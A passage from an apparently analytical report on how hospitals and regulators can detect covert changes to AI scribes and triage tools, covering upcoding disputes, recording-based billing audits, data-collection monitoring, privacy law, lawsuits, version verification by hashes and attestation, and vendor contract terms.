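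Hospitals reply that doctors used to bill too little because they were too busy to record all their work. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) also cites older and sicker patients, changed coding guidelines, and the movement of simpler care out of hospitals. LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026) reports that vendors blame the billing system rather than AI.

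The hospitals' explanation is plausible, particularly for office visits, where a tired doctor can forget to record much of what was discussed. But one of their main pieces of evidence is circular. The American Hospital Association cites a rise of about 5 percent in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024 as a sign of sicker patients. That index averages the payment weights of a hospital's DRGs, so it also rises when hospitals code the same patients more intensively.

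The association also accuses insurers of hypocrisy. It cites an estimate from Congress's Medicare advisers that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans, and complains that some insurers automatically cut payments for high-level visits without reading the notes. Both complaints may be justified, but they are not evidence about whether hospitals' scribes are accurate.

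Trilliant largely sides with the hospitals, arguing that fraud is unlikely because it would take a conspiracy among unrelated health systems or their suppliers. But bills could become inflated without a conspiracy, since a single large vendor's choice about what to include could raise them at many hospitals that never intended it. Trilliant also describes AI scribing as "inherently rules based", which may be true of a layer that assigns codes but not of a language model drafting a note.

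Part of the disagreement is about what the payment is for. Suppose a patient's haemoglobin drops after bowel surgery, and staff only repeat the test. The hospital can say that the patient had anaemia and the record now shows it, while the insurer can say that the higher tier exists to pay for extra care and the patient received almost none. US coding rules fall between these positions, since they allow a secondary diagnosis if it needed evaluation, treatment, monitoring or a longer stay. Both sides could agree on the facts and still dispute whether one repeated test was enough.

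### Why adoption studies miss a later change

Billing can rise by the same amount whether an AI scribe corrects underbilling or introduces overbilling. If a hospital billed 500 of every 1,000 visits at a high level before adopting a scribe and 600 afterwards, the scribe corrected an error only if visits like the additional 100 had always deserved the high level. The claims would be identical either way. A better comparison group would not help, because it can show only that the scribe caused the increase, not whether the increase was justified.

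Adoption studies compare doctors who use a scribe with doctors who don't, so they don't isolate covert changes a vendor makes to a scribe doctors already use. Holmgren and colleagues pooled data from all versions of two products over about 20 months of use and found that the increase in RVUs grew with time after adoption. Doctors may have been learning to use the tool, or the vendors may have changed it, and an average across versions can't distinguish between these explanations.

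An insurer could do better by comparing clinics before and after a release date, as with the triage models. But claims don't record which scribe, or which version of it, drafted the note, so the insurer would need that information from the clinics or the vendor. Even then, it wouldn't know whether the update had made the bills more or less accurate.

### Claims comparisons in court

US courts have faced the same ambiguity. The False Claims Act lets private parties sue on the government's behalf over false bills and keep part of the money recovered. In *Integra Med Analytics v. Providence*, a data analysis company sued the Providence hospital chain under this law. Integra compared Medicare claims and alleged that Providence added certain severe secondary diagnoses much more often than other hospitals did. It also pointed to a consultancy that had advised Providence's doctors on how to word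 their notes.

In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that the case should not go ahead. The figures were consistent with fraud, but also with the possibility that Providence had become better than its peers at coding what Medicare allows. Medicare had told hospitals there was nothing wrong with making full use of coding opportunities, as long as the medical record supported them. A year earlier, a different appeals court had rejected a similar suit by Integra against the Texas chain Baylor Scott & White.

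These rulings concerned what an accuser must allege before a case can proceed, and they don't make claims data useless as evidence. Investigators can use a comparison to decide which hospitals, codes and months to examine. The comparison is stronger evidence when combined with something that better coding can't explain, such as a chart audit in which most of the diagnoses turn out to be unsupported, or internal instructions to add diagnoses. An AI scribe makes the billing harder to check, because the software that suggested a code may also have written the medical record that is supposed to support it.

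### An audit from recording to bill

A recording of the visit can be used to check billing without relying on the scribe's own account. Trilliant argues that anyone who suspects false billing can check the digital record that scribes create of every visit. But GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a short review from the investigative agency of the US Congress, warns that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts, and that few independent studies of accuracy exist. It calls the tools' overall effect on health spending uncertain.

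A hospital has to arrange in advance to keep recordings of visits. It asks patients for permission to keep the audio for an audit, then randomly samples visits from those who agree. It should choose the visits after they are over, so that doctors don't edit the sampled notes with special care. For each visit, it keeps the audio, the unedited AI draft, the signed note, the suggested codes, any prompts shown, the final bill and the software version.

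Three professional coders then code each visit, one from the recording, one from the AI draft and one from the signed note. None of them sees the bill, the date or the AI's version, and the hospital gives all the notes the same layout so that a new heading doesn't reveal which version produced them. A second person also codes some of the material, to show how often coders disagree even when they work from the same source.

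The coder with the recording also needs the test results, examination findings and medical history that the doctor had at the time. Doctors don't say everything aloud, so without this material the coder would mark many legitimate diagnoses as unsupported.

Invented results for two versions, in average RVUs per visit, might look like this:

| What the value is based on | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
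| Recording and earlier records | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| AI draft | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| Signed note | 1.41 | 1.48 |
| Actual bill | 1.42 | 1.52 |

The gap between the recording and the bill grew from 0.02 to 0.12. The step from recording to draft added 0.08, doctors' edits removed 0.01, and the step from signed note to bill added 0.03. The hospital would ask the vendor about the drafting instructions first, and then about the code suggestions.

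A hospital that has not yet bought a scribe could use the same method to address the wider dispute, by recording some visits for which doctors write their own notes. If doctors bill 1.30 on average and the recordings support 1.40, they have been underbilling, and a scribe that raises the average to 1.40 has corrected the bills. Any increase beyond that would need another justification.

### Counting two kinds of error

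Averages can hide what happened to individual diagnoses, so the coders should count unsupported ones separately from omitted ones. Suppose the recordings and earlier records support 500 diagnoses across a sample of visits. The original scribe leaves out 30 of them and adds 10 that nothing supports. The table shows two possible updates:

| | Original | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported diagnoses | 500 | 500 | 500 |
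| Omitted from the notes | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Unsupported but in the notes | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Total in the notes | 480 | 500 | 500 |

Both updates add 20 diagnoses, and the bills might rise by the same amount. Update A makes the notes more complete, as the American Hospital Association would predict, while Update B makes them less accurate. A hospital that tracked only the total number of diagnoses could not tell the updates apart. It might even welcome B, because the total now matches the number of supported diagnoses.

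A third count, of diagnoses that nobody acted on, is useful for cases like the untreated anaemia. HCC Buddy recommends checking each risk-adjusted diagnosis for signs that the clinician monitored, evaluated, assessed or treated it. If an update mostly adds real conditions that nobody acted on, the vendor may have adjusted the scribe to search for billable diagnoses.

The number of visits needed depends on how often the errors occur. If the share of notes with an unsupported diagnosis rises from p₁ to p₂, a common approximation for the number of visits to check per version is:

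n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a rise from 2 to 10 percent takes about 135 visits per version, and a rise from 2 to 5 percent about 585, for an 80 percent chance of detection at the 5 percent significance level. If coding one visit from all three materials takes an hour, the second comparison would take coders almost 1,200 hours. Few hospitals could do that for a product with a new release every two weeks.

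Playing the saved recordings to the new version takes less work than the full audit. Both versions draft notes from the same conversations, so fewer visits are needed, and coders have to examine only the diagnoses that appear in one draft and not the other. As in the earlier tests of scribes, each recording should be played several times. A diagnosis that appears in nine of ten new drafts and one of ten old ones is good evidence of a change. The full audit can be reserved for releases that fail this test.

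Replay doesn't show how doctors respond to the new drafts. Between audits, a hospital can track how often doctors delete a diagnosis or add a hedge under each software version. Zhou and colleagues found that clinicians' edits moved further toward uncertainty with one vendor's product than with the other's, though the two may have served different specialties. A jump in these edits within one clinic on the day of a release would be easier to interpret than a difference between vendors. A fall would be as ambiguous as a fall in overrides of a triage model.

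Prompts are the hardest part to audit. If an update prompts doctors to ask every patient over 60 about kidney disease, the recordings will contain those conversations, the notes will match, and the gap will stay at zero. The hospital can instead look for a rise in the billing value of the recordings themselves, after adjusting for the mix of patients. It could also switch off the billing prompts for a random half of visits, which raises fewer ethical problems than hiding a triage score, as long as none of the prompts concern safety. If the conditions that doctors discover only when prompted rarely lead to treatment, the prompts probably increase billing more than they help patients.

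## Checking whether a system has begun to collect more data

A system can collect more patient data without changing any triage score, note or bill, so the tests described so far could all miss it. A hospital can detect some of this collection by monitoring what data the product requests and sends, but it usually can't see what the vendor does with the data afterwards.

| Change | Where it would show |
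|---|---|
| Longer recordings | Size and timing of uploads |
| More of the medical record read | The record system's access log |
| Extra questions to patients | Transcripts and screens |
| Longer storage | Only the vendor's servers |
| Reuse for training, or sale | Only the vendor's servers, or a buyer's |

Any of these changes can have a good reason. A scribe that reads last year's test results may write a better note, and longer storage lets a doctor recover a lost recording. An investigator therefore also has to ask whether the extra data improve the service the hospital bought.

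### Permissions and access logs

An outside vendor's product usually reads the medical record through an interface, and the hospital grants the product permission by category, such as medications or test results. The hospital can save the list of permissions at purchase and compare it with what each new version requests. The list won't change, however, if the vendor asked for broad permissions at the start and has only now begun to use them.

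A hospital can use the access log to check whether a product has begun to collect more data. For each version, the hospital counts how many items of each kind the product reads per visit, using the same test patients each time. If version 1 reads 12 items from a test patient's record and version 2 reads 90, including ten years of letters, the hospital can ask the vendor why the new version needs the extra items.

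The log records what the product read but not what it kept. It also records which account made a request, but this may not establish who was behind the request. Olsen (2026), in *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*, reports that Epic had accused SelfRx, a firm that manages chronic conditions, of retrieving more than 100,000 records for financial gain. SelfRx said it did not know who had taken them, and Epic dropped its claims against the firm.

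Logs are least useful when the vendor of the health record system also makes the AI, as is the case at most US hospitals that use predictive models. The data may already be on that vendor's computers, and the vendor's own software writes the log.

### Volume and destination of traffic

Network equipment can record how much data a product sends, and to which addresses, even when encryption hides the contents. To compare two versions of a scribe, staff can play scripted consultations of different lengths to a test account. Invented results might look like this:

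| Upload size | 10-minute visit | 20-minute visit |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2.5 MB | 4.9 MB |
| New version | 3.7 MB | 6.1 MB |

Both versions send 0.24 MB for each additional minute, so the audio format probably hasn't changed. But the new version sends 1.2 MB more per visit, however long the visit lasts. The extra data could be five minutes of audio that the app recorded before or after the consultation, or it could be documents from the patient's record. Staff can repeat the test with a patient whose record is almost empty. If the extra 1.2 MB disappears, it came from the record.

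Measuring the size of uploads is a poor way to detect added text. One second of audio can take up as much space as about 650 words, so a vendor could add a patient's entire medication list to an audio upload without noticeably changing its size.

A new destination, such as the address of an advertising company, would be a clearer warning. But many companies rent space from the same few cloud providers, so an address often doesn't identify who receives the data. The vendor can also forward data to others from its own servers. Some traffic never crosses the hospital's network, for example when a doctor's phone uses a mobile connection or a record system hosted elsewhere sends data directly to the vendor.

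### Reading what the product sends

A hospital can read what the system sends by routing traffic from its own devices through a proxy, a computer that decrypts each message, copies it and encrypts it again before sending it on. The devices have to trust the proxy's security certificate, and some apps won't connect because they accept only the vendor's certificate. Some contracts forbid this kind of inspection, so the hospital should get written permission first. It should also use invented patient data, because the proxy copies everything that passes through it.

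Inspection can reveal an added medication list that volume measurements would miss. If the vendor won't allow inspection, the hospital can ask for a readable log of each request, but would then rely on the vendor to make that log complete.

### Counting questions

A chat-based triage tool can collect more data by asking patients for it. Someone playing a patient with a fixed set of facts can use each version of the tool 30 times while staff count the questions it asks. If the average per conversation rises from 8 to 11, staff identify the new questions and test whether the answers affect the advice.

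For example, the tool might have started asking for the patient's employer. Staff run each of 60 randomly chosen cases twice, varying only that answer, and the advice never changes. By the 3/q rule used earlier to size an audit set, they can be about 95 percent confident that the answer matters in fewer than 5 percent of such cases. That makes triage a less likely reason for the question but doesn't rule it out, because a patient's job can matter in rare cases, such as chemical exposure.

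AI scribes mostly record conversations, but they can also prompt doctors to ask patients more questions. The hospital can count these prompts for each version of the scribe and compare recordings across versions to see whether doctors' questions have changed.

### Marked synthetic records

A hospital can also plant records of invented patients whose details exist nowhere else, such as an email address created for the purpose, and look for those details later. It sends the records through the product like real ones, over a connection that cannot trigger orders or bills. If an advertisement arrives at the address, someone passed the data on. Using different details for each vendor and version shows which copy leaked. The hospital also has to limit which of its own staff can open the records, because otherwise the leak could have come from them.

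It is harder to check whether the vendor has trained a model on the hospital's records. The hospital can put a random code, such as a made-up device number, in several records. A tester then compares the probability that the vendor's next model assigns to that code with the probabilities it assigns to 999 similar codes that nobody sent, using the same sentence for each. If the model wasn't trained on the planted code, the code has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. A finished scribe normally doesn't show these probabilities, so a regulator with access to the model is better placed to run this test.

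Finding a marker is strong evidence, but failing to find one proves little. If each of 100 marked records independently had a 2 percent chance of surfacing after a sale, the chance of seeing at least one would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 percent. But if the vendor removed all email addresses before selling the data, the chance would be zero. Models also often fail to memorise details that appear only a few times in their training data.

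### Testing a deletion certificate

A deletion certificate is a vendor's written statement that it has erased certain data. It should list the systems, dates, backups and subcontractors it covers. GAO notes that scribe vendors' retention practices vary, so the hospital needs to set in the contract how long vendors may keep data. The hospital can still keep its own recordings for billing audits.

To test a deletion certificate, the hospital asks for marked records after their deletion date, through the product's search, its export function and the vendor's support desk. The certificate was wrong if any record comes back, but if none does, the hospital knows only that it can no longer reach them. The vendor might still have copies in backups or in a training dataset, and deleting a recording does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. An outside auditor with access to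 the vendor's storage could check for copies, but might not know everywhere to look.

### What privacy law allows

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, requires a hospital to sign a contract with any vendor that handles identifiable patient information on its behalf. The vendor may use the information only as that contract and the law allow. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains in *May a health information organization (HIO), acting as a business associate* that removing patients' identities is a use of the information, so the contract must permit it. Once the data are properly de-identified, HIPAA lets the vendor use or disclose them for any purpose, although other laws may still apply.

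A single contract clause that lets a vendor de-identify patient data can also permit the vendor to train on that data and sell it. A hospital that discovers such reuse should read its contract before accusing the vendor of a breach. Recordings are harder to de-identify than text because HIPAA's standard list of identifiers to remove includes voice prints.

According to an archived HHS answer, *Is a covered entity liable for, or required to monitor, the actions*, HIPAA doesn't require hospitals to monitor whether a vendor keeps to the privacy terms, but they must take reasonable steps if they learn of a material breach. The law firm ZwillGen says HHS itself can take action against vendors directly for improper use of patient information or for failing to hand over records.

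The purpose limitation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and bars them from further processing that is incompatible with those purposes. Research and statistics can count as compatible with suitable safeguards. A vendor working for a hospital is normally a processor, which may handle data only on the hospital's documented instructions. If the vendor decides to train its own product on the data, it becomes responsible for that use and needs its own legal basis, plus one of the special grounds for processing health data.

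Anonymous data fall outside the GDPR, but removing the identifiers on the US list does not guarantee anonymity. The test is whether anyone could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used. A transcript without a name might still identify a patient by mentioning a rare disease, a small town and an unusual job.

Under either law, a hospital has no reliable technical way to verify that a vendor isn't training on its data, selling de-identified copies or keeping backups too long. It has to rely on the vendor's word, an outside audit or an investigator with legal powers.

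### Quiet changes to terms

A vendor might also disclose new data uses only in revised terms that few customers read. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned about this in a February 2024 blog post, *AI (and other) Companies*. It said that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to announce looser data practices only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy (quoted in Security Boulevard, *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data*, 2024). The FTC gave two examples of such practices: sharing data with third parties and using data for AI training.

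The post is a warning rather than a new rule, but the FTC has enforced the principle before. Two decades earlier it charged Gateway Learning, the company behind Hooked on Phonics, with changing its privacy policy without notice so it could share customers' data. In 2023 it took action against the prescription discount service GoodRx and the online counselling service BetterHelp for allegedly sharing users' health information with advertisers despite promising privacy. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million and BetterHelp $7.8 million. Neither case involved a vendor altering a hospital's AI system.

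Private suits over similar sharing continued in 2026. Bloomberg's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026) reports that Express Scripts, an online pharmacy, must face a claim that its website's tracking code sent health information to Meta. A judge also refused to dismiss a suit accusing Veradigm of disclosing patient portal visitors' health information to Google, according to Law360's *Veradigm Can't Shake Suit Over Patient Portal Data Tracking*. Veradigm was called Allscripts when it bought Practice Fusion. Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal* reports that a judge said in October he would approve a $59.5 million settlement over a menstrual tracking app that shared data with Google.

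Website tracking is easier to investigate than a scribe vendor's reuse of recordings, because tracking code typically runs in the visitor's browser, where a technician can watch what it sends.

### Lawsuits over AI scribes

In late 2025 Jose Saucedo, a patient, sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, over its use of the scribe Abridge. Saucedo says he learned of the recording only when he read his notes from a July appointment (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). The notes allegedly said he had consented, which he denies. According to the complaint, Sharp apologised and told him the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month.

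According to an estimate in the complaint, Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. The complaint also cites state-law damages of $5,000 per violation, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax, so the total could in theory exceed $500 million. Sharp has declined to comment on the case, which was still open in April 2026, according to eMarketer's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*.

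Saucedo's claims concern consent, not a later change by the vendor. He could discover the recording because his notes mentioned it, but longer storage or reuse for training would not have appeared there.

Later complaints allege such uses with less direct evidence. In April 2026, patients sued two other Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, over the same scribe. Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges "upon information and belief" that Abridge's systems keep or process the recordings, and says this handling "may involve" access for model improvement. Lawyers use such wording for claims their clients believe but cannot yet prove.

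A parent's lawsuit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio goes further, alleging that Abridge used the recordings to improve its products. The hospital told Van Alstin in November 2026 that it strongly disputes the allegations (*Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports another new suit, which claims that healthcare providers' use of AI violates Pennsylvania's wiretapping law.

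Patients may struggle to obtain the recordings. A Washington judge ruled that they have no right to audio from the exam room and compared such recordings to handwritten notes, according to the AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*.

Courts also disagree about whether plaintiffs must show that a vendor used their data. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes a California case against Invoca, whose software analyses customer calls. The judge held that, under the state's privacy law, the plaintiffs only had to allege that Invoca was capable of using the calls for its own purposes. An Illinois judge, applying federal law, dismissed a claim over AI transcription of calls to dental clinics because the transcription was part of the service the phone company sold.

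The Californian approach would help patients who cannot inspect a vendor's servers, since contracts and marketing material may show what the vendor can do with recordings. Even so, in July 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit accusing Google of tracking private communications through its Gemini assistant, partly because the plaintiffs had not specified what data Google accessed, according to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*. The judge allowed them to amend the complaint.

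## Verifying which version is running

A hospital can also seek direct evidence of which software is running, instead of inferring a change from the system's behaviour. This can reveal changes that replay misses, such as one that affects no case in the audit set. But most of this evidence requires the vendor's cooperation.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Who must cooperate | What it leaves open |
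|---|---|---|---|
| Version number | What the vendor calls the release | Vendor | Whether the software under that name has changed |
| Hash | Whether a file matches an earlier one | Whoever holds the file | Whether the live system uses the file, and what a change does |
| Signed release log | That the vendor made these entries and has not rewritten them | Vendor | Whether the entries are true and complete |
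| Hospital-controlled hosting | Which files are installed | Vendor, by supplying a copy | What the files do, and what they fetch from elsewhere |
| Hardware attestation | Which software a protected server loaded | Vendor, server owner and chip maker | What that software does, and anything outside the protected area |
| Inference verification | Whether a text came from the stated model and settings | Someone with the model's weights, and usually the provider | The parts of the product around the model |

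### Version numbers

UK rules in force since October 2024 require healthcare providers to keep a register of software that helps interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation. The register must include the current version and the year it was installed. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests listing other AI devices too. A hospital should record the exact date and time of installation, because a year is too coarse to match an alarm to a release.

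A version number alone can't confirm which version is running, because a vendor can change a prompt or a threshold without changing the number. DeepSeek similarly kept one model name through ten releases. Hospitals may not have a full record of version numbers either. More than a third said in a survey by the market research firm Black Book that their tracking of data inputs and model versions was incomplete, according to HIT Consultant.

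### Hashes and signed logs

A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit string from a file of any size. Anyone who repeats the calculation on an identical file gets the same string, and finding a different file that produces it is practically impossible.

The vendor can hash the weights, system prompt, thresholds, billing rules and customer settings separately when the hospital accepts the product. If only the prompt's hash differs a month later, the hospital knows that only the prompt changed. But the hash doesn't show whether the change was benign. Raising a threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 produces a completely different hash, and so does adding a blank line to the settings file.

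A vendor can disclose a file's hash without disclosing the file, but if the file is short, someone could guess its contents. For example, a threshold with two decimal places has only about 100 possible values, so a competitor could hash them all and find the match. The vendor can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it and showing that string only to an inspector.

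If the vendor calculates the hashes on its own servers, the hospital still has to trust that it used the files that are actually running. A signed release log makes it harder for the vendor to change its story later. The vendor signs each entry with a secret key, and the hospital checks the signature with a matching public key. Each entry also includes the hash of the one before it:

hᵢ = hash(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

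If the vendor rewrites the entry for March, every later hash changes, and a hospital that saved the April hash will notice. Hospitals can also compare their latest hashes to check that the vendor gave them all the same log. Settings that legitimately differ between customers need a separate log. These checks don't reveal a change that the vendor never logged.

### Hosting and hardware attestation

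A hospital that runs the software on its own computers can calculate the hashes itself and block updates it hasn't approved. It also needs to control outgoing connections, because the installed program might still fetch its threshold from the vendor or send text to a foundation model elsewhere. A program can also be written to behave differently after a certain date, and every hash would still match.

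Hardware attestation provides similar evidence when the vendor or a cloud company runs the server. A security component in the server hashes the software as it loads and signs a report of the hash with a key that the chip maker vouches for. The hospital sends a new random number with each request, and the signed report must contain that number, so the vendor can't reuse an old report.

The hospital's encrypted connection also has to end inside the attested software. Otherwise the vendor could attest one server and send patients' data to another. The report must also cover settings loaded after start-up, which may include a threshold. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from processors with these protections, so attestation is strong evidence but not proof. The report contains only a hash, so somebody still has to examine the software to find out what it does.

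### Checking a language model's words

Inference verification tests whether a particular text came from the model and settings that the provider claims to use. This is difficult because a language model chooses its words partly at random. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem by having the provider and the checker use the same random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. The checker runs a trusted copy of the model on the same text and sees which token the copy would have chosen at each step. More than 98 percent of the tokens match if the provider has followed the specification.

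For each mismatch, the method measures how close the choice was:

δ = (ℓₑ + T × gₑ) − (ℓᵣ + T × gᵣ)

Here e is the token the checker expected and r is the one it received. The model gives each token a raw score, ℓ. The software adds a random number, g, multiplied by the temperature, T, to each score and picks the token with the highest total.

Suppose the temperature is 1. "Likely" has a raw score of 4.8 and a random number of 0.9, for a total of 5.7. "Probable" has a raw score of 5.0 and a random number of 0.3, for a total of 5.3. The checker therefore expects "likely". If the provider returned "probable", δ is the difference between the totals, 0.4. Small differences between computers can flip near ties like this one, but they rarely produce large gaps. The checker averages δ over many tokens and compares the average with the range from trusted runs.

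The researchers tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. The method detected compression to 4 bits per number within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999 even when they allowed at most 1 percent false alarms. Detecting compression of only the model's working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For the largest model, the standard score could reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the checker used the same hardware and software as the provider, but not when the trusted runs came from several kinds of hardware.

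A second version of the method compares compressed fingerprints of the model's activations and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. The provider has to send the fingerprints with the text. They show that the stated model could have processed the text, but not that the model wrote it.

Both versions of the check require the model's weights, so a hospital can't use them on a scribe built on a closed model. The model's owner could use them, and so could an auditor with access from the owner. The checker would also need the complete prompt. If the vendor had secretly added a sentence to it, the expected tokens should differ, though the researchers did not test that. The check would not detect a layer that adds billing codes after the model has finished.

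Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle let a vendor prove which model it used without revealing the weights, but they are still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about half an hour per token for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a 2,000-token note would take about six weeks.

### What to ask for in the contract

A vendor has little reason to provide any of this evidence unless the contract requires it. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that health systems obtain notice of material changes, version histories, audit logs and independent audits. They should also be able to pause the AI or, where feasible, return to an earlier version.

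If the contract requires notice only of "material" changes, the vendor may decide that a new prompt is not material. A clearer clause would require two weeks' notice before any of the listed hashes changes, which would give the hospital time to replay its audit set on the new version. The vendor could install an urgent security fix first and report it within a day.

Each notice should also state the purpose of the change and its expected effect. A vendor might write that it is raising the threshold to reduce false alarms, and that it expects 10 percent fewer flags with no increase in missed urgent patients. The hospital can test that prediction. If patients instead lose their flags mainly when the beds are full, the results contradict the vendor's written statement. The vendor may have been mistaken, but the notice makes it hard to give a different explanation later.

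Hospitals can ask for a fixed version and a right to refuse updates. Vendors can fairly object that supporting 200 customers on 30 versions is expensive, that old software can contain security holes, and that an old version may work badly with a new scanner. The two sides could agree to let the hospital postpone updates for 90 days, except for security fixes.

The right to return to an earlier version is useless if nobody has kept that version working. The Cleveland hospital whose calcium scores dropped could not automatically return to version 1.3. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) makes the hospital's IT team and the vendor jointly responsible for rolling back the software, so the contract needs to require the vendor's help.

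The vendor's suppliers need the same duties, because a scribe company can't give notice of a change it doesn't know about. *The contractual vacuum*, which concerns public bodies that buy AI, proposes a "Transitive Audit and Forensic Access Right", whose name implies that the right to inspect extends through the vendor to its suppliers. If a large model provider refuses to accept such a clause from a small scribe company, the vendor can at least promise to request a dated model version, pass on every notice it receives, and run its own tests between notices.

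### What hospitals obtain

No published survey appears to count how often hospitals get these terms. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* states that few agreements contain proper monitoring requirements, but it gives no figure, and the firm advises on such agreements. Healio (2024) quotes a speaker who told healthcare providers that the AI company will probably supply the contract, in which case negotiations start from the vendor's terms.

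The available surveys address version verification only indirectly. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports that 92 percent of organisations evaluate outside AI tools before deployment, using methods from formal test cases to limited pilots. That figure comes from 25 executives and covers the product as bought, not later versions. Black Book's *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates*, based on 182 hospital leaders, urges hospitals to put audit rights in all vendor agreements but does not report how many already have them.

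Buyers in other countries also find ordinary contracts unsuited to these products. *International qualitative case studies of system-level approaches* quotes a health strategist in Catalonia who says "we can't buy AI as if it were a fixed product" and wants the contract to require continuous monitoring.

### What professional bodies recommend

The Royal College of Radiologists' August 2025 draft, *Practical guidance to Post-market surveillance of Artificial Intelligence tools*, advised departments to ask how suppliers manage and announce updates and whether they revalidate performance afterwards. The final version, from March 2026, kept these questions and added one about support for the hospital's own revalidation. Neither version recommends hashes or a right to refuse updates. The final guidance excludes language model tools and productivity software outside imaging, so it doesn't apply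 to AI scribes.

US guidance from September 2025 covers a wider range of products, including documentation and billing software. The guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. It recommends settling during contracting who will monitor a tool. It also calls for a channel for vendors to report model changes that might require an unplanned check. It recommends audit rights only for checking how vendors use data.

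The guidance advises checking tools that inform clinical decisions more often than tools for administration or documentation. This is sensible for patient safety, but it means less frequent checks on the products most able to raise bills.

In 2026 CHAI published more detailed playbooks, and the Joint Commission began a voluntary certification programme. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the programme certifies hospitals' governance and monitoring, not individual AI products. A certified hospital should be better able to notice a change, but its certificate is not evidence that its triage model is still the one it bought.

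### How much access an auditor needs

Hospitals and regulators could also ask for more than black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that black-box tests alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. A system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so tests can miss rare failures. An auditor with only black-box access can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

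"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" distinguishes two kinds of access beyond querying the model. White-box access lets auditors examine the model itself, including its weights and activations, and retrain it to look for hidden abilities. Outside-the-box access covers code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about performance, since reading code is a poor way to find out how many urgent patients a model misses. But a hospital investigating a covert change also needs to know what the vendor altered and why, and testing outputs often can't reveal that.

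*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box audits as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because they show how the system would behave in practice. It adds that they avoid some of the risks of deeper access, and it leaves open when an auditor should have that access. This position is compatible with much of Casper and colleagues' argument.

For clinical systems, there is a stronger case for examining company documents than for examining model weights. In the AuditBench experiments, tools for examining a model's internals helped the AI investigator little or not at all, although comparing old and new weights has worked better elsewhere. Company documents provided decisive evidence about EviCore, naviHealth and Practice Fusion. An auditor who can read the release log, the old and new settings and the vendor's internal tests may not need the weights.

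Vendors object that inspectors could leak trade secrets, or that stolen weights could be misused. The concern is legitimate, as a competitor would benefit from seeing a scribe's prompts. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks. Financial auditors work under confidentiality terms and conflict-of-interest rules, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. AI auditors could work on the developer's premises, or run their tests through an interface that prevents them from copying the model. The interface would need careful design, because some combinations of internal data would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

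### Escrow and confidential inspection

Under an escrow agreement, the vendor deposits a copy of every release with an independent company. The deposit would include the weights, prompts, settings and instructions for running them. The hospital keeps only the hashes. If a dispute arises, an inspector opens the deposit and checks that its hashes match the hospital's.

The vendor might have deposited one version and run another. To check, the inspector can run the deposited version on inputs the hospital stored at the time and see whether it reproduces the recorded outputs. The inspector can then compare the old and new releases and tell the hospital only what changed and in which direction. For example, the inspector could report that the vendor had raised the threshold for level 2 and changed nothing else. Vohra's settlement already requires an outside review of its software, though as a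 remedy for alleged fraud.

Escrow works poorly for a scribe built on another company's closed model, because the vendor has no weights to deposit. The model's supplier would have to make its own deposit or admit an inspector. The FDA's proposed master file would similarly let a supplier give the agency details without disclosing them to the device maker.

### The cost to small hospitals

Even with good contract terms, someone must read the notices and run the tests. Testing a product with 26 releases a year, at six hours per release, takes 156 hours. Ten such products would take 1,560 hours, most of one employee's working year. The Health Sector Coordinating Council divides the work among security, compliance, legal, clinical and procurement staff, and advises organisations to adapt the division to their size. In a small hospital, one person may fill several roles.

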